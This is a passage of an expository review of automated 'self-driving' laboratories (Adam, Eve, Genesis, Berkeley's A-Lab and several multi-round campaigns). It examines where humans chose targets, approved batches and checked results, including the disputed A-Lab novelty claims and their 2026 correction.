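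An "experiment" in these figures is one strain growing in one medium in a single well. Testing one gene against one metabolite took a full plate of 96 wells, so 1,000 experiments amount to about ten such tests. The 2009 results cover 90 pairs of gene and metabolite, which Adam could have started in nine days at one plate per pair. Adam recorded 26,495 growth curves across all its investigations, which would take nearly four weeks to start at 1,000 a day. Both durations are calculated from throughput, as the 2009 article does not report the actual duration. Throughput also excludes the time people spent writing the model beforehand and checking the conclusions afterwards.

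### How people checked Adam's conclusions

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. Twelve of the hypotheses had no previous evidence and passed the usual significance threshold (p < 0.05). A literature search found good existing evidence for another six, whose enzymes the software had treated as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The team counts these six as a positive control, which is fair because the software reached the known answers without having them. One more hypothesis was probably wrong, and the growth data did not support the last.

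The probable error shows why someone had to check more than the statistics. The software proposed that a gene called BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All 11 metabolites that should have affected a strain without glutaminase did affect the strain without BCY1, and the probability of a chance result was below 0.0001. But biologists already had good evidence that BCY1 helps to regulate other enzymes, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include this regulation or any other alternative explanation. Because the growth difference was real, more repeats would only have strengthened the statistical support for the software's proposal. The *Supporting Online Material* leaves open the possibility that the gene does both jobs.

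By contrast, the software's hypothesis about a gene called MEU1 was correct according to the literature, but the growth evidence for it was weak, with a probability of 0.14. Anyone who judged hypotheses by this probability alone would have accepted the likely mistake and rejected a correct answer.

People also ran direct tests, but only on the three genes linked to the lysine enzyme. They purified the protein that each gene encodes and found that all three proteins catalysed the reaction. They also built strains with two of the genes missing, and those results were also consistent. KEGG already listed one of the three genes, YGL202W, which is among the six known cases. The enzyme assays therefore confirmed two of the 12 new hypotheses, and the other ten rested on Adam's growth data and the team's reading of the literature.

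Summaries of these checks vary. Sparkes and colleagues write that manual experiments verified three conclusions and the literature supported "a further 6". Their total counts YGL202W twice. In Scientific American, King counts seven known results and describes all 20 hypotheses as experimentally confirmed, although two had missed the threshold. He also wrote, two years after publication, that nobody had pointed out any mistakes but that, as far as he knew, no outside group had tried to reproduce the results.

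The records clearly separate the robot's work from the human checks. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* lists 20 automated studies, one per gene, separately from the manual ones. The author contributions credit "ADAM" with the automated experimentation and name four people for the manual experiments.

### Adam's rerun of the 2004 task

To demonstrate repeated cycles, the team had Adam redo the 2004 task, in which each result affected the next choice. Adam did slightly better than the average of the original runs. The repeat is better evidence that Adam closed the loop than the search for orphan genes, because the software drew the orphan gene hypotheses from databases before any yeast grew.

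The team plotted accuracy against the number of rounds and against cost in pounds. One graph labels the rounds "time", but a round is not a fixed number of hours. The rerun was meant to show that a machine could take over carrying the plates without making the answers worse, and it did. It doesn't show that Adam reached those answers in fewer days. Growing the yeast took more than half of each 48-hour round in 2004, and a robot can't speed up that growth. Adam could probably save time by working overnight and running many more strains at once, but a comparison by rounds would not detect either advantage.

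King explains in Scientific American that when Adam's software chose experiments, the only expense it counted was the price of the chemicals, and that a better method would also account for time. The software was therefore not designed to save time.

### Eve: choosing the assay and the library

Eve, which the group commissioned in early 2009, looked for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs against neglected tropical diseases*, describe three stages. Eve first tested a large set of compounds once each, then retested the promising ones at several doses, and finally used a model to choose further compounds. People had to decide what would count as promising before screening began.

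The team built its assays from engineered yeast. Malaria parasites and humans both need an enzyme called DHFR, and yeast can live with either version in place of its own. The team made one strain with the human enzyme and others with the enzyme from a parasite, including a drug-resistant form, and grew them in the same well. A useful compound slows only the parasite strains, while a general poison slows them all, so the assay filters out many toxic compounds at the start. Each assay took about one person-month to build and cost roughly $15,000.

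People also chose the libraries. The main one held about 14,400 compounds, which Sparkes and colleagues say were selected from a supplier's full catalogue in two steps. The first applied a standard rule of thumb for drug-like molecules and left 200,000. The second grouped similar structures and kept a diverse selection. The other library held about 1,600 approved drugs. Eve could not make new molecules, so its candidates were limited to the compounds in these libraries.

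### Which of Eve's cycles were real

Eve's third stage fitted a linear model that predicted a compound's activity from its chemical structure. The software then scored each untested compound as T + β√var(T), where T is the predicted activity, √var(T) is the uncertainty of the prediction, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. If compound A has a predicted activity of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and compound B has 8 with an uncertainty of 4, A scores higher when β is 0.5 (10.5 to 10), but B scores higher when β is 1 (12 to 11). As with expected improvement in the dye-mixing campaigns, a compound with a lower predicted activity can rank first because its prediction is more uncertain.

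| Stage | Compounds | Robot or simulation | How the compounds were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library screening | About 14,400 diverse compounds and 1,600 approved drugs | Robot | People chose the libraries; Eve tested everything in them |
| Hit confirmation | Hits from the screening | Robot | By their screening results |
| Trial of model-guided selection | Two rounds, the first with 96 compounds | Robot | Software, from 9,600 candidates |
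| Full loop | 4,800 to start, then three rounds of 96 | Robot | Software, after the initial screen |
| Economic comparison | Many rounds of 96 | Simulation, using stored screening results | Software |

Eve's physical test of model-guided selection was therefore short. Williams and colleagues compared model-guided selection with ordinary screening over thousands of simulated cycles, in which the software looked up results that Eve had already collected. This is a reasonable way to compare selection methods, but it involved no robot runs and no work to keep a robot supplied.

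Eve's best-known result in the 2015 article was TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug. Eve found it by screening the library of approved drugs and retesting the hits, without using the model, because the team considered that library too small for model-guided selection. People then tested the compound on purified enzymes and found that the enzyme from one malaria parasite, *Plasmodium vivax*, was about 1,000 times more sensitive to it than the human version. The review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* wrongly attributes the malaria finding to Eve's use of machine learning to prioritise hits.

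### Who moved the work between Eve's stages

In 2010, Sparkes and colleagues planned for software to monitor the mass screen, stop it when there were enough hits and switch Eve to the next stage. The 2015 system was less complete than this. Williams and colleagues report that people had to run certain programs by hand at different stages of the cycle, though they add that these steps were predetermined and could have been automated. People also maintained the robot and its supplies. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues add in a poster, *Eve*, that someone loaded the yeast into the dispensers by hand. By the team's description, all of this was manual labour, but the loop stopped for some of it, and they do not say for how long.

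They also state that defining the problem and engineering the assays was "the extent of human intellectual effort". That leaves out at least one decision. After the two trial rounds, the team compared several ways of combining the single-dose screening results with the more detailed retests, then ran the full loop with the one that worked best. Nobody picked compounds by hand, but people signed off between batches by using early results to change how the software would process later ones.

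### What the economic model assumed

The simulations fed an economic model that compared guided selection with screening the whole library. As Williams and colleagues define it, the gain is

Nₑ(Tₘ − T꜀ + Cₘ − C꜀) + Nₓ(T꜀ + C꜀ − Uₕ) + Nₘ(Tₘ + Cₘ).

Nₑ is the number of compounds Eve tests, Nₘ the number it skips and Nₓ the number of hits it misses. T is the cost of time per compound and C is the cost of material. The subscript m refers to mass screening and c to the more careful guided tests. Uₕ is the value of a hit. The first term is usually a loss, because guided tests cost more per compound. The second term is the loss from missed hits, minus the cost of retesting them. The third is the saving on skipped compounds.

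Whether guided selection is better than mass screening depends partly on how much a hit is worth. Suppose, hypothetically, that a mass-screening test costs 1 unit and a guided test costs 2, and that Eve tests 5,000 compounds, skips 9,400 and misses 10 hits. If a hit is worth 100 units, guided selection saves 9,400 on skipped compounds but loses 5,000 to the higher cost of testing and 980 to missed hits, for a net gain of 3,420. If a hit is worth 1,000 units, the loss from missed hits rises to 9,980, and guided selection has a net loss of 5,580. Someone has to decide what a missed drug candidate is worth, because no experiment on Eve could settle that.

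The team tried a wide range of costs and found that guided selection paid off under most of them. For the malaria target shown, it was best to stop after testing between a third and a half of the library. The team assumed that hits are equally common in libraries of any size, and so expected larger libraries to bring larger savings. The formula has no separate term for building the assay, buying the robot or waiting for a person to start the next program. Sparkes and colleagues admitted in 2010 that they would not yet call their robots cost-effective compared with human scientists.

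Testing fewer compounds also doesn't guarantee finishing in fewer days. Eve could screen more than 10,000 compounds a day, depending on the assay, so testing the 9,600 left after the initial screen would have taken about one more day at that rate. Each guided round tested only 96, and the yeast had to grow before the software could choose again. For a library this small, testing everything may well have been quicker. Guided selection is easier to justify when compounds are scarce or a library holds millions.

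### What Genesis changes

Adam and Eve worked within models and libraries that people had fixed in advance, but their successor, Genesis, is meant to revise the model itself. *Genesis* (Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for the system to improve a detailed model of yeast metabolism through hundreds of thousands of changes, recording each change and the reasons for it. One component, LGEM+, which Gower (2024) also discusses, has already proposed 2,094 hypotheses for improving such a model. People corrected Adam's model by hand before the run began.

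The team plans to use 1,000 small bioreactors, in which a computer controls how the yeast grows, and to start 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment each day. A person approving every cycle would have about 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, so any sign-off would have to cover large groups of experiments or the rules for choosing them. The team also wants software to divide resources among competing lines of research, which the head of a laboratory normally does.

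Tiukova and colleagues aimed for a hundredfold cost advantage over a human scientist in a standard laboratory. In August 2024 they had 12 working bioreactors, but they had not yet fully connected the chemical analysis to them or built a control system that could handle 1,000 cycles a day.

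## The Berkeley A-Lab: people approved the targets first and re-examined the results later

Researchers checked Adam's conclusions before publishing them, but at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, the check that settled the official count came two years after publication. The A-Lab's robots make inorganic powders by solid-state synthesis, mixing solid ingredients (precursors) and heating them until they react. A team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder gave the lab a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and it spent 17 days trying to make them.

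The first version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 "novel" compounds from 58 targets. Nature published that version on 29 November 2023 and a correction on 19 January 2026. The corrected version reports 36 of 57 and no longer presents the compounds as new to science. The PubMed Central copy still gives 41 of 58 in the one-sentence summary under the corrected abstract.

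### Choosing the 57 targets

The team started from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. They took entries with no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of measured structures. They kept a compound if the calculations showed that breaking down into other compounds would lower its energy by less than 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, or not at all.

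They then ruled out compounds of only one or two elements, anything radioactive, very rare or toxic, and types awkward to handle, such as sulfides. To avoid compounds that somebody had already made, they removed every composition that appeared in a handbook or in recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates. Because the A-Lab handles samples in open air, the team next calculated whether each candidate would react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water vapour, and 146 passed.

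As a last filter, the team manually selected 57 targets from the 146, "for which precursors were readily available". This is the clearest sign-off point in the campaign, because people dropped 89 candidates that the software had passed. The choice took little judgement if the team only checked which ingredients were in stock, but the team does not say whether it also favoured targets that looked easy to make. Doing so would have raised the success rate before the robots started. This one round of approval covered all the experiments that followed, an average of about six per target.

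The filter for known compounds let many through. The supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* lists published reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 targets. Notation may explain some of the misses. The target MgTi2NiO6 has the same composition as Ni0.5Mg0.5TiO3, which is listed in the ICSD, but a search that compared the formulas as written would treat them as different.

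### How the software chose recipes and read the results

For each target, the software proposed up to five initial recipes by analogy with 33,343 published procedures. The first recipe used the most common precursor for each element, and the others used precursors from procedures for known compounds that a language-based model rated as similar to the target. For MgNi(PO3)4, the first recipe combined magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. The second used a different ammonium phosphate, which had been used to make a similar compound, BaMg2(PO4)2.

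Another model predicted a heating temperature for each recipe. The team chose to average these predictions and use one temperature per target, 900 °C in this example, so that all the recipes for a target could share a furnace. They also limited the A-Lab to simple precursors that are stable in air, which sometimes left the software with only poor routes to a target. Both rules affected many experiments without anyone reviewing individual recipes.

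Robots weighed and mixed the powders, dried them, and loaded up to eight samples into each of four furnaces. After four hours at full temperature, the samples cooled, and another robot ground them and passed them to an X-ray diffractometer, which records the angles at which a powder scatters X-rays strongly. The resulting pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged. A mixture produces the peaks of all its compounds at once, and some peaks overlap.

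The software analyzed each pattern in two steps. A neural network trained on simulated patterns identified the compounds that seemed to be present. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of each crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This also gives each compound's share by weight. The A-Lab had no experimental reports of its targets, so it compared its samples' patterns with ones calculated from predicted structures. The targets contained 33 elements, but Szymanski and colleagues had trained the refinement program on only eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

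The software stopped working on a target once it made up more than half of a sample. Otherwise a program called ARROWS3 looked for a better recipe. It assumes that solids usually react two at a time, and that a recipe can stall if an early reaction forms something so stable that little energy is left for the last step. ARROWS3 repeated a failed recipe at a temperature 300 °C lower to find out which compounds formed first, then looked for precursors that would avoid the overly stable ones. It stored every reaction between a pair of solids, 88 in all, and skipped recipes whose outcome it could already predict.

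Most of the successes did not depend on this feedback. Thirty of the 36 targets were made with the initial recipes, which the software could have written before any experiments ran. ARROWS3, the part of the campaign that fits the definition of a closed loop, found recipes for the other six and improved the yield of three more.

### One target, CaFe2P2O9

CaFe2P2O9, a calcium iron phosphate, is one of the targets that needed feedback. The supplement describes 13 experiments in five rounds. The letters stand for different sets of precursors.

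| Round | Recipes | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1,100 °C | Glassy samples with little of the target |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 800 °C | The same two phosphates in every sample, Ca3(PO4)2 and FePO4 |
| 3 | E, F | 800 °C | E as before; F showed peaks that matched no known compound |
| 4 | E, F | 900 °C | E almost unchanged; F contained CaFe3P3O13 |
| 5 | F | 1,000 °C | 75% CaFe2P2O9 |

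The samples in the first round had probably melted and failed to crystallise on cooling. The second round showed that the cooler route also failed because, once the calcium and iron had formed separate phosphates, only 8 meV per atom remained to drive the reaction between them. ARROWS3 therefore proposed two combinations of precursors that included pairs whose reactions it had not yet recorded. Recipe F used the same calcium source and ammonium phosphate as recipe B, but a different iron oxide. It led to CaFe3P3O13, from which the last step releases 77 meV per atom, enough to form the target.

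Szymanski and colleagues mention no human decision in this sequence, although people had written the rule that ended it once the yield exceeded 50%. A person approving each round might well have paused at the third, when recipe F gave peaks that nobody could identify, but that recipe turned out to be the one that worked. At the published heating rates, each round took about seven hours before cooling, so the five rounds needed at least 35 hours.

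### What people did during the 17 days

The team describes the campaign as needing "minimal human intervention". People first loaded plastic vials, crucibles, grinding balls and bottles of precursor powder. During the run, they cleaned the diffractometer's sample holders whenever the clean ones ran out, and they could refill or replace powders without stopping the workflow. In an undated description of the system, Berkeley Lab says researchers were still adding features, including robots to restock supplies and change precursors.

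People also fixed faults while the other stations kept running. Most faults were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, and people fixed most of them by following prepared instructions. A few needed an improvised solution. The laboratory lost about one sample in 200 to broken crucibles, and each time someone had to remove the sample and record the loss in the software.

The average exception rate was 3.9%, but this covers 2,455 samples over a year and a half, and the team gives no separate figure for the 17 days. It is unclear whether the rate counts faults per sample or per task. If per sample, the campaign's 353 samples would have had about 14 faults. If per task, and each sample went through the five tasks the team names, the total would be nearer 70, or about four a day. Somebody therefore had to be available to handle faults, but this work gave that person no say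 in what the A-Lab would make.

Another human task is harder to classify. In the methods section, the team writes that "manual analysis is performed" when the automated refinement gives a poor fit. The team does not specify who did this, when, for how many samples, or how poor the fit had to be. It is also unclear whether the new reading went back to the software. If someone reinterpreted a pattern during the 17 days and ARROWS3 used the result to choose the next recipe, that person helped direct the campaign. Any reinterpretation after the 17th day affected only which results the team accepted.

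People later refitted all the diffraction patterns by hand to confirm the 36 successes, and the team says this did not influence the run. That statement does not clearly extend to the earlier manual analysis of poor fits. In the loop as described, automated refinements go straight to the management software, which suggests that people did this analysis afterwards, but whether it influenced the run should be recorded as unknown. The benchmarking article therefore went further than the evidence allows when it called the A-Lab's loop entirely independent of human supervision.

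After the run, people also retried 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab had failed to make. They repeated six at higher temperatures. They reground and reheated the other five, an option the software did not have. Two of the 11, Y3In2Ga3O12 and Mg3NiO4, worked. The team does not count these human successes among the 36, but some of the other totals include them.

### The challenge: poor fits, neglected disorder and no new materials

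Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted objections on X. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to re-examine the original 41 compounds and the two that people had finished by hand. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*).

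Leeman and colleagues first argued that the automated pattern fitting was unreliable. Of the 36 compounds then classed as full successes, 18 had fits they considered too poor to mean anything. For K2TiCr(PO4)3, for example, the fit left several peaks unexplained, all from chromium oxide, a common impurity. The critics also say that no overall score can replace looking at the plot, because one small missing peak may barely change the score yet rule out the proposed structure.

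Their other main argument concerned atomic disorder. In a crystal with equal amounts of magnesium and nickel, each metal can have its own set of positions (ordered), or the two can share positions at random (disordered). The Materials Project represents every compound as ordered, because whole atoms are much easier to calculate with than random mixtures, but real oxides are often disordered. A database can therefore "predict" an ordered compound whose disordered version chemists have known for decades.

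MgTi2NiO6 is one such case. Magnesium and nickel were meant to be ordered in the target, whereas they are mixed in the known mineral-like compound. The two diffraction patterns differ only slightly in the heights of some peaks, and Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's data with the known compound and a little nickel oxide. They found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 of the 36 cases. In eight, the structure in the A-Lab team's data files was not the one the team had set out to make. When an ordered structure fitted badly, people had substituted a disordered version and still counted the synthesis as a success. Leeman and colleagues saw this as changing the prediction to match the result.

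The critics accepted three compounds as correctly made: MnAgO2, Y3In2Ga3O12 and CaFe2P2O9. All three were already in the literature, so the critics counted no discoveries. People had finished Y3In2Ga3O12 by hand, which leaves two compounds for the autonomous run.

CaFe2P2O9 was the only one of the 43 in which the critics found no significant problem, and their verdict that it was "not new" is open to question. The earlier report describes a natural mineral and came out in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted their manuscript, so the A-Lab had probably made the compound before anyone else had described it. It still doesn't count as new under the strict rule that a material must be unpublished on the day a paper appears.

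Leeman and colleagues did not have the raw measurements, so they reconstructed them from the published plots, and they do not present their fits as definitive. For many of the phosphates, they matched the pattern to known compounds without a full refinement. Their analysis is enough to show that the A-Lab team had not proved its case, which was the critics' main point, but it is weaker evidence of what each powder contained.

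A separate criticism, by Cheetham and Seshadri, often appears alongside this one. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that they examined the crystals predicted by Google DeepMind's GNoME project, and that their findings do not apply to the A-Lab's experiments.

### The reply and the correction

Ceder answered Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he supplied new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt" that a person could produce better refinements. He wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do outside it. This is a fair description of the experiment, but it doesn't answer the question of whether the samples contained the new compounds the team had announced.

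The formal response took much longer. The article's change history dates the correction to 19 January 2026, although the notice's identifier contains "2025". *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) also places it in that month. In the *Author Correction*, the team explains that by "novel" they had meant new to the platform and "not necessarily new to science". The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The team also removed one target, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because it had been in the training data by mistake, which reduced the original count to 40 of 57. They then refitted the patterns by hand, and referees reviewed the new analysis, which supported 36 of the 40. The other four were inconclusive because diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds.

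The same numbers recur with different meanings, and the two figures of 36 do not refer to the same compounds.

| Count | Who gives it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Original article | Everything credited to the autonomous run, including seven samples that were less than half target |
| 43 | Leeman and colleagues | The 41, plus two finished by hand |
| 36 | Leeman and colleagues | Samples that were more than half target, including the two finished by hand |
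| 3 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues | Compounds they accept as made, all of them known, one finished by hand |
| 36 of 57 | Corrected article | Targets from the autonomous run that manual refitting supported |
| 38 of 57 | Corrected article | Those 36, plus two finished by hand |
| 38 of 54 | Corrected article | The same 38, leaving out three targets whose calculated stability the team no longer trusts |

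Much of the gap between 36 and 3 comes from different definitions of success. The A-Lab team counts a target as made if the powder contains either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it. In their manual refitting, they checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the peaks. Leeman and colleagues reject treating the two versions as equivalent, because order affects properties such as magnetism and conductivity, and because the disordered versions were already known. A powder of disordered MgTi2NiO6 can therefore be a success for one group and a failure for the other, even if they agree on its composition and structure.

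The correction largely concedes the point about novelty but keeps most of the identifications. The available evidence reasonably supports the claim that the A-Lab made powders with the intended composition and basic structure for many of its targets, but not the claim that it discovered 36 materials.

### Seventeen days of experiments, two years to settle the count

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. The correction barely changed this throughput, because misidentifying a powder doesn't affect how long the robot takes to make it. But the correction reduced the number of confirmed targets from 41 to 36, which lowered the rate from 2.4 a day to 2.1, a fall of about 12%.

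Dairaghi gives the same 12% as the share of patterns that the software had misread, which isn't quite right. Five of the original 41 compounds were removed, which is 12%, but one of them was removed because of the training data. The manual refitting found the other four, or 10% of 40, ambiguous rather than wrong.

The acceptance rule affects the rate far more than the correction does. If only the two compounds that Leeman and colleagues accept from the autonomous run count, the rate falls from two a day to one every eight or nine days, with the same robots, recipes and furnace hours.

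Settling the count took much longer than running the experiments. The preprint of the critique (2024) appeared on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the original article, and the journal version followed on 7 March. The correction came 782 days after the original article, 46 times the length of the campaign. Until then, a reader relying on the official record would have had the wrong number. Most of that interval presumably went on correspondence, refereeing and waiting rather than checking. The seventeen-day figure covers running the experiments and producing a first reading of them, so a speed claim based on it leaves out the final sign-off.

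### Would an earlier check have caught the errors?

Some errors did not involve diffraction. A chemist who searched the literature for each of the 57 targets before the run would have found most of the earlier reports that the team later listed. Someone could also have caught Zn2Cr3FeO8 by checking the targets against the training data. These checks would have taken no robot time, and they would have prevented the most damaging part of the dispute, which was over the word "novel".

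An early look at the diffraction patterns would probably have caught the worst fits as well, since Palgrave spotted serious problems from the published data. An ordered crystal of Zn3Ni4(SbO6)2, for example, should produce a strong peak at 17.9°, but the measured pattern lacks it. The software stopped working on a target once it calculated a yield above half, so a false result ended the search. A person checking during the run could have rejected that result and kept the target in the queue while the robots were still available.

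In other cases, looking at the pattern sooner would not have settled anything. The ordered and disordered forms of MgTi2NiO6 are too similar for a routine scan to tell apart. For MgV4Cu3O14, the scans started at 10° and so missed the peak at 9.3° that would distinguish the two forms. The four inconclusive targets remained ambiguous even after the team had plenty of time to refit them by hand. An early reviewer could at most have flagged such samples and asked for another kind of measurement while the powder was still available. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* likewise calls for independent measurements in future campaigns.

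The question a reviewer asks also matters. People examined some of these patterns before publication, since the manual analysis included substituting disordered structures. They seem to have asked whether some version of the target could fit the data. Leeman and colleagues argue that they should also have asked whether a known material could explain the data equally well. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) specifies that, with powder diffraction, a researcher can judge disorder only by fitting both an ordered and a disordered model. If reviewers had checked earlier but considered only the target, most of the same claims would probably have passed.

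An early check of the patterns would have changed the count by about four under the team's own definition, but it could have removed nearly all of the count if the reviewer had used the critics' definition.

If an expert needed 20 minutes for a first look at each pattern, reviewing all 21 patterns a day would have taken seven hours. Reviewing only the samples in which the software had found the target, about 30% of the total, would have taken roughly two hours a day. Each heating lasted about seven hours, so a check between furnace loads need not have delayed the robots much. A full refinement takes longer than a first look, however, and Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if human analysis sets the pace. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the dispute, told Chemistry World that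 a knowledgeable person would still be needed until software could handle atoms that share positions.

Ceder's group has since changed how it reads diffraction patterns. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tests many combinations of known compounds against a pattern and keeps every combination that fits well. If several do, a person can choose between them or order further measurements. Dara does not work out which atoms share a position, so an expert must still assess disorder. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026), researchers who used Dara re-inspected every pattern after their campaign. The software had identified the main compounds correctly throughout, but had missed some minor impurities and sometimes fitted several compounds to a single peak.

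Human review has become a routine step in later work with the A-Lab. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a data set of reactions between pairs of precursors, researchers went through the software's proposed refinements one at a time and confirmed or rejected each. They redid the wrong ones by hand and graded the reliability of every refinement. The data set includes 1,950 refinements from 1,351 scans. In the 17-day campaign, by contrast, people had approved the targets as a single list.

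## Campaigns of many rounds: what people decided between batches

In a campaign that runs in rounds, people can refuse experiments each time the software proposes a new batch, which a single list of targets doesn't allow. A person "releases" a batch by letting the machines run it. It matters whether anyone could have held a batch back, whether anyone did, and whether the machines ever stood idle waiting for people.

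Five well-known campaigns differed in what people decided between batches. At the University of Liverpool, a robot drove between instruments to find better mixtures for making hydrogen from water (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, *A mobile robotic chemist*, 2020). A program called CAMEO searched for an optical memory material (Kusne, Yu and colleagues, *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*, 2020). SAMPLE looked for enzymes that tolerate heat (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, 2024). At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Koscher, Canty and colleagues made dye-like molecules (*Autonomous, multiproperty-driven molecular discovery*, 2023). Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and co-workers divided a search for organic laser materials among five laboratories and first described it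 in a preprint (*Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters*, 2023).

Software planned the experiments in all five.

| Campaign | Candidate space | Size of a round | Duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile chemist | Mixtures with ten variables | 16 samples, two of them controls | Eight days | A mixture about six times as active as the starting one |
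| CAMEO | 177 blends of germanium, antimony and tellurium | One blend | About 10 hours, 19 rounds | A blend with nearly three times the bandgap change of a standard material |
| SAMPLE | 1,352 enzymes | Three enzymes for each of four software agents | Just under six months, 20 rounds | Enzymes at least 12 °C more heat-tolerant than the starting ones |
| Dye-like molecules | Variants of four molecular cores | About 98 finished molecules on average | Three rounds; the abstract gives no dates | 294 molecules |
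| Organic lasers | Molecules that can amplify light | Not given in the abstract | Two months | 21 materials |

### What people ruled out before the mobile robot started

When light strikes the Liverpool team's catalyst, a polymer called P10, it frees electrons that are used to make hydrogen and leaves behind positive charges, or "holes". Another ingredient, the hole scavenger, has to use up these holes. The team looked for a biological alternative to the benchmark scavenger, triethanolamine, which comes from petrochemicals.

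Before the main campaign, the robot screened candidate scavengers, according to the supplement by Burger and colleagues. It mixed each one with 5 milligrams of P10, put it under a lamp for an hour and measured the hydrogen. If a sample produced more than one micromole, the robot automatically tested it five more times. Most candidates produced little or no hydrogen. Cysteine, an amino acid, looked promising, and the team built the search around it even though it produced hydrogen more slowly than triethanolamine.

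In the main campaign, the software could vary the amounts of P10, cysteine and other ingredients, including three dyes, sodium hydroxide, sodium disilicate and a surfactant. It could not try the scavengers that had failed the screen, and triethanolamine isn't among the liquids listed for the search. Because the screen had tested each scavenger without the other additives, a scavenger that works only alongside a base, for example, would have been dropped before the software could try the combination. Ada's team had similarly narrowed its search by rejecting urea after a hotplate test.

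In *A mobile robotic researcher*, the thesis behind the project, Burger (2020) describes the aim as automating the researcher "completely during the experiment". The restriction to the experiment is important because people had already made many of the chemical choices by the time it began.

### Forty-three batches without human release

The robot's 688 experiments make exactly 43 batches of 16. Every batch included two controls with a fixed recipe. If the 688 experiments include these controls, the software chose the other 602 mixtures.

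Burger and colleagues compare the mobile robot with their earlier semi-automated method, in which a researcher had to collect the last results and run an algorithm by hand to get the next batch. The mobile robot system chose the next batch "(effectively) instantaneously" and needed no user input after half a day of preparation. The supplement describes no step at which a person could approve or refuse a batch, and it mentions no refusal. Because the team explains how one batch led to the next, this omission is better evidence that nobody signed off between batches than silence alone would be.

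People could still stop the robot with an emergency button, and eight cameras recorded the stations around the clock. When a fault occurred, an operator could often judge from the images whether it was safe to continue and restart the system remotely. This was exception handling, because the operator was judging the equipment and not the value of a mixture. By July 2019, about one sample in 200 ran into a fault, a rate that would have meant three or four faults in the campaign.

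People restocked the system by hand, and it texted the operator when vials, ingredients or storage space ran low. Its input stations held 39 racks and each batch used one, so somebody probably had to restock at least once to complete 43 batches. Trained staff could do this while the robot worked, so it need not have caused a delay.

The slowest step was measuring the hydrogen with a gas chromatograph, which took 232 minutes per batch, against 184 minutes for dispensing and illumination together. The robot prepared one batch while the chromatograph analysed another, and averaged 6.2 batches a day. Preparation took 48 minutes less than analysis, so a chemist could probably have reviewed every batch without reducing throughput, as long as each review took less time than that and somebody was available roughly every four hours, including at night.

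The team describes the mobile robot as at least ten times faster than its semi-automated method, measured in researchers' time. For 1,000 experiments, the semi-automated method needed five days of a researcher's time and the robot needed half a day. The difference in elapsed time is much smaller. The team puts the semi-automated method at 12 days, including a weekend, and the robot would also take nearly 12 days at the 86 experiments a day it averaged in the campaign. The robot's advantage was that it freed the researcher and let the software learn after every 16 samples instead of every 100.

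People checked the result afterwards by preparing the best mixture by hand and testing it under simulated sunlight. It was 5.6 times as active as a cysteine control, reasonably close to the 6.3 times the robot had measured under its own lamps.

### What delayed SAMPLE

SAMPLE's software also chose the enzymes for every round, but the campaign lasted months. It searched a family of enzymes that break down sugar chains. Rapp and colleagues started with a natural enzyme called Bgl3, chose five relatives that share 70–80% of its sequence and divided all six into interchangeable fragments. They added fragments from two computational design methods and ordered 34 pieces of DNA in total. Joining these in the permitted arrangements gives 1,352 enzymes, and the software could choose only from these.

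The computationally designed fragments were of little use. Only two of the seven tested enzymes that contained them worked, and both tolerated heat poorly. The best enzymes were made entirely of natural fragments.

Four identical copies of the software, which the team calls agents, searched separately, using a statistical model rather than a language model. To score an untested enzyme, an agent calculated how far its predicted heat tolerance was above the lowest prediction, added the prediction's uncertainty, and multiplied the sum by the probability that the enzyme would work at all. Suppose enzyme A has a predicted advantage of 10 °C, an uncertainty of 4 °C and a 90% chance of working, while B has 14 °C, 10 °C and 50%. A scores 12.6 and B scores 12, so the agent chooses A first, even though B would probably be better if it worked. To choose the other two enzymes for the round, the agent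 updated its model as if the first had given exactly the predicted result, then scored the remaining enzymes again.

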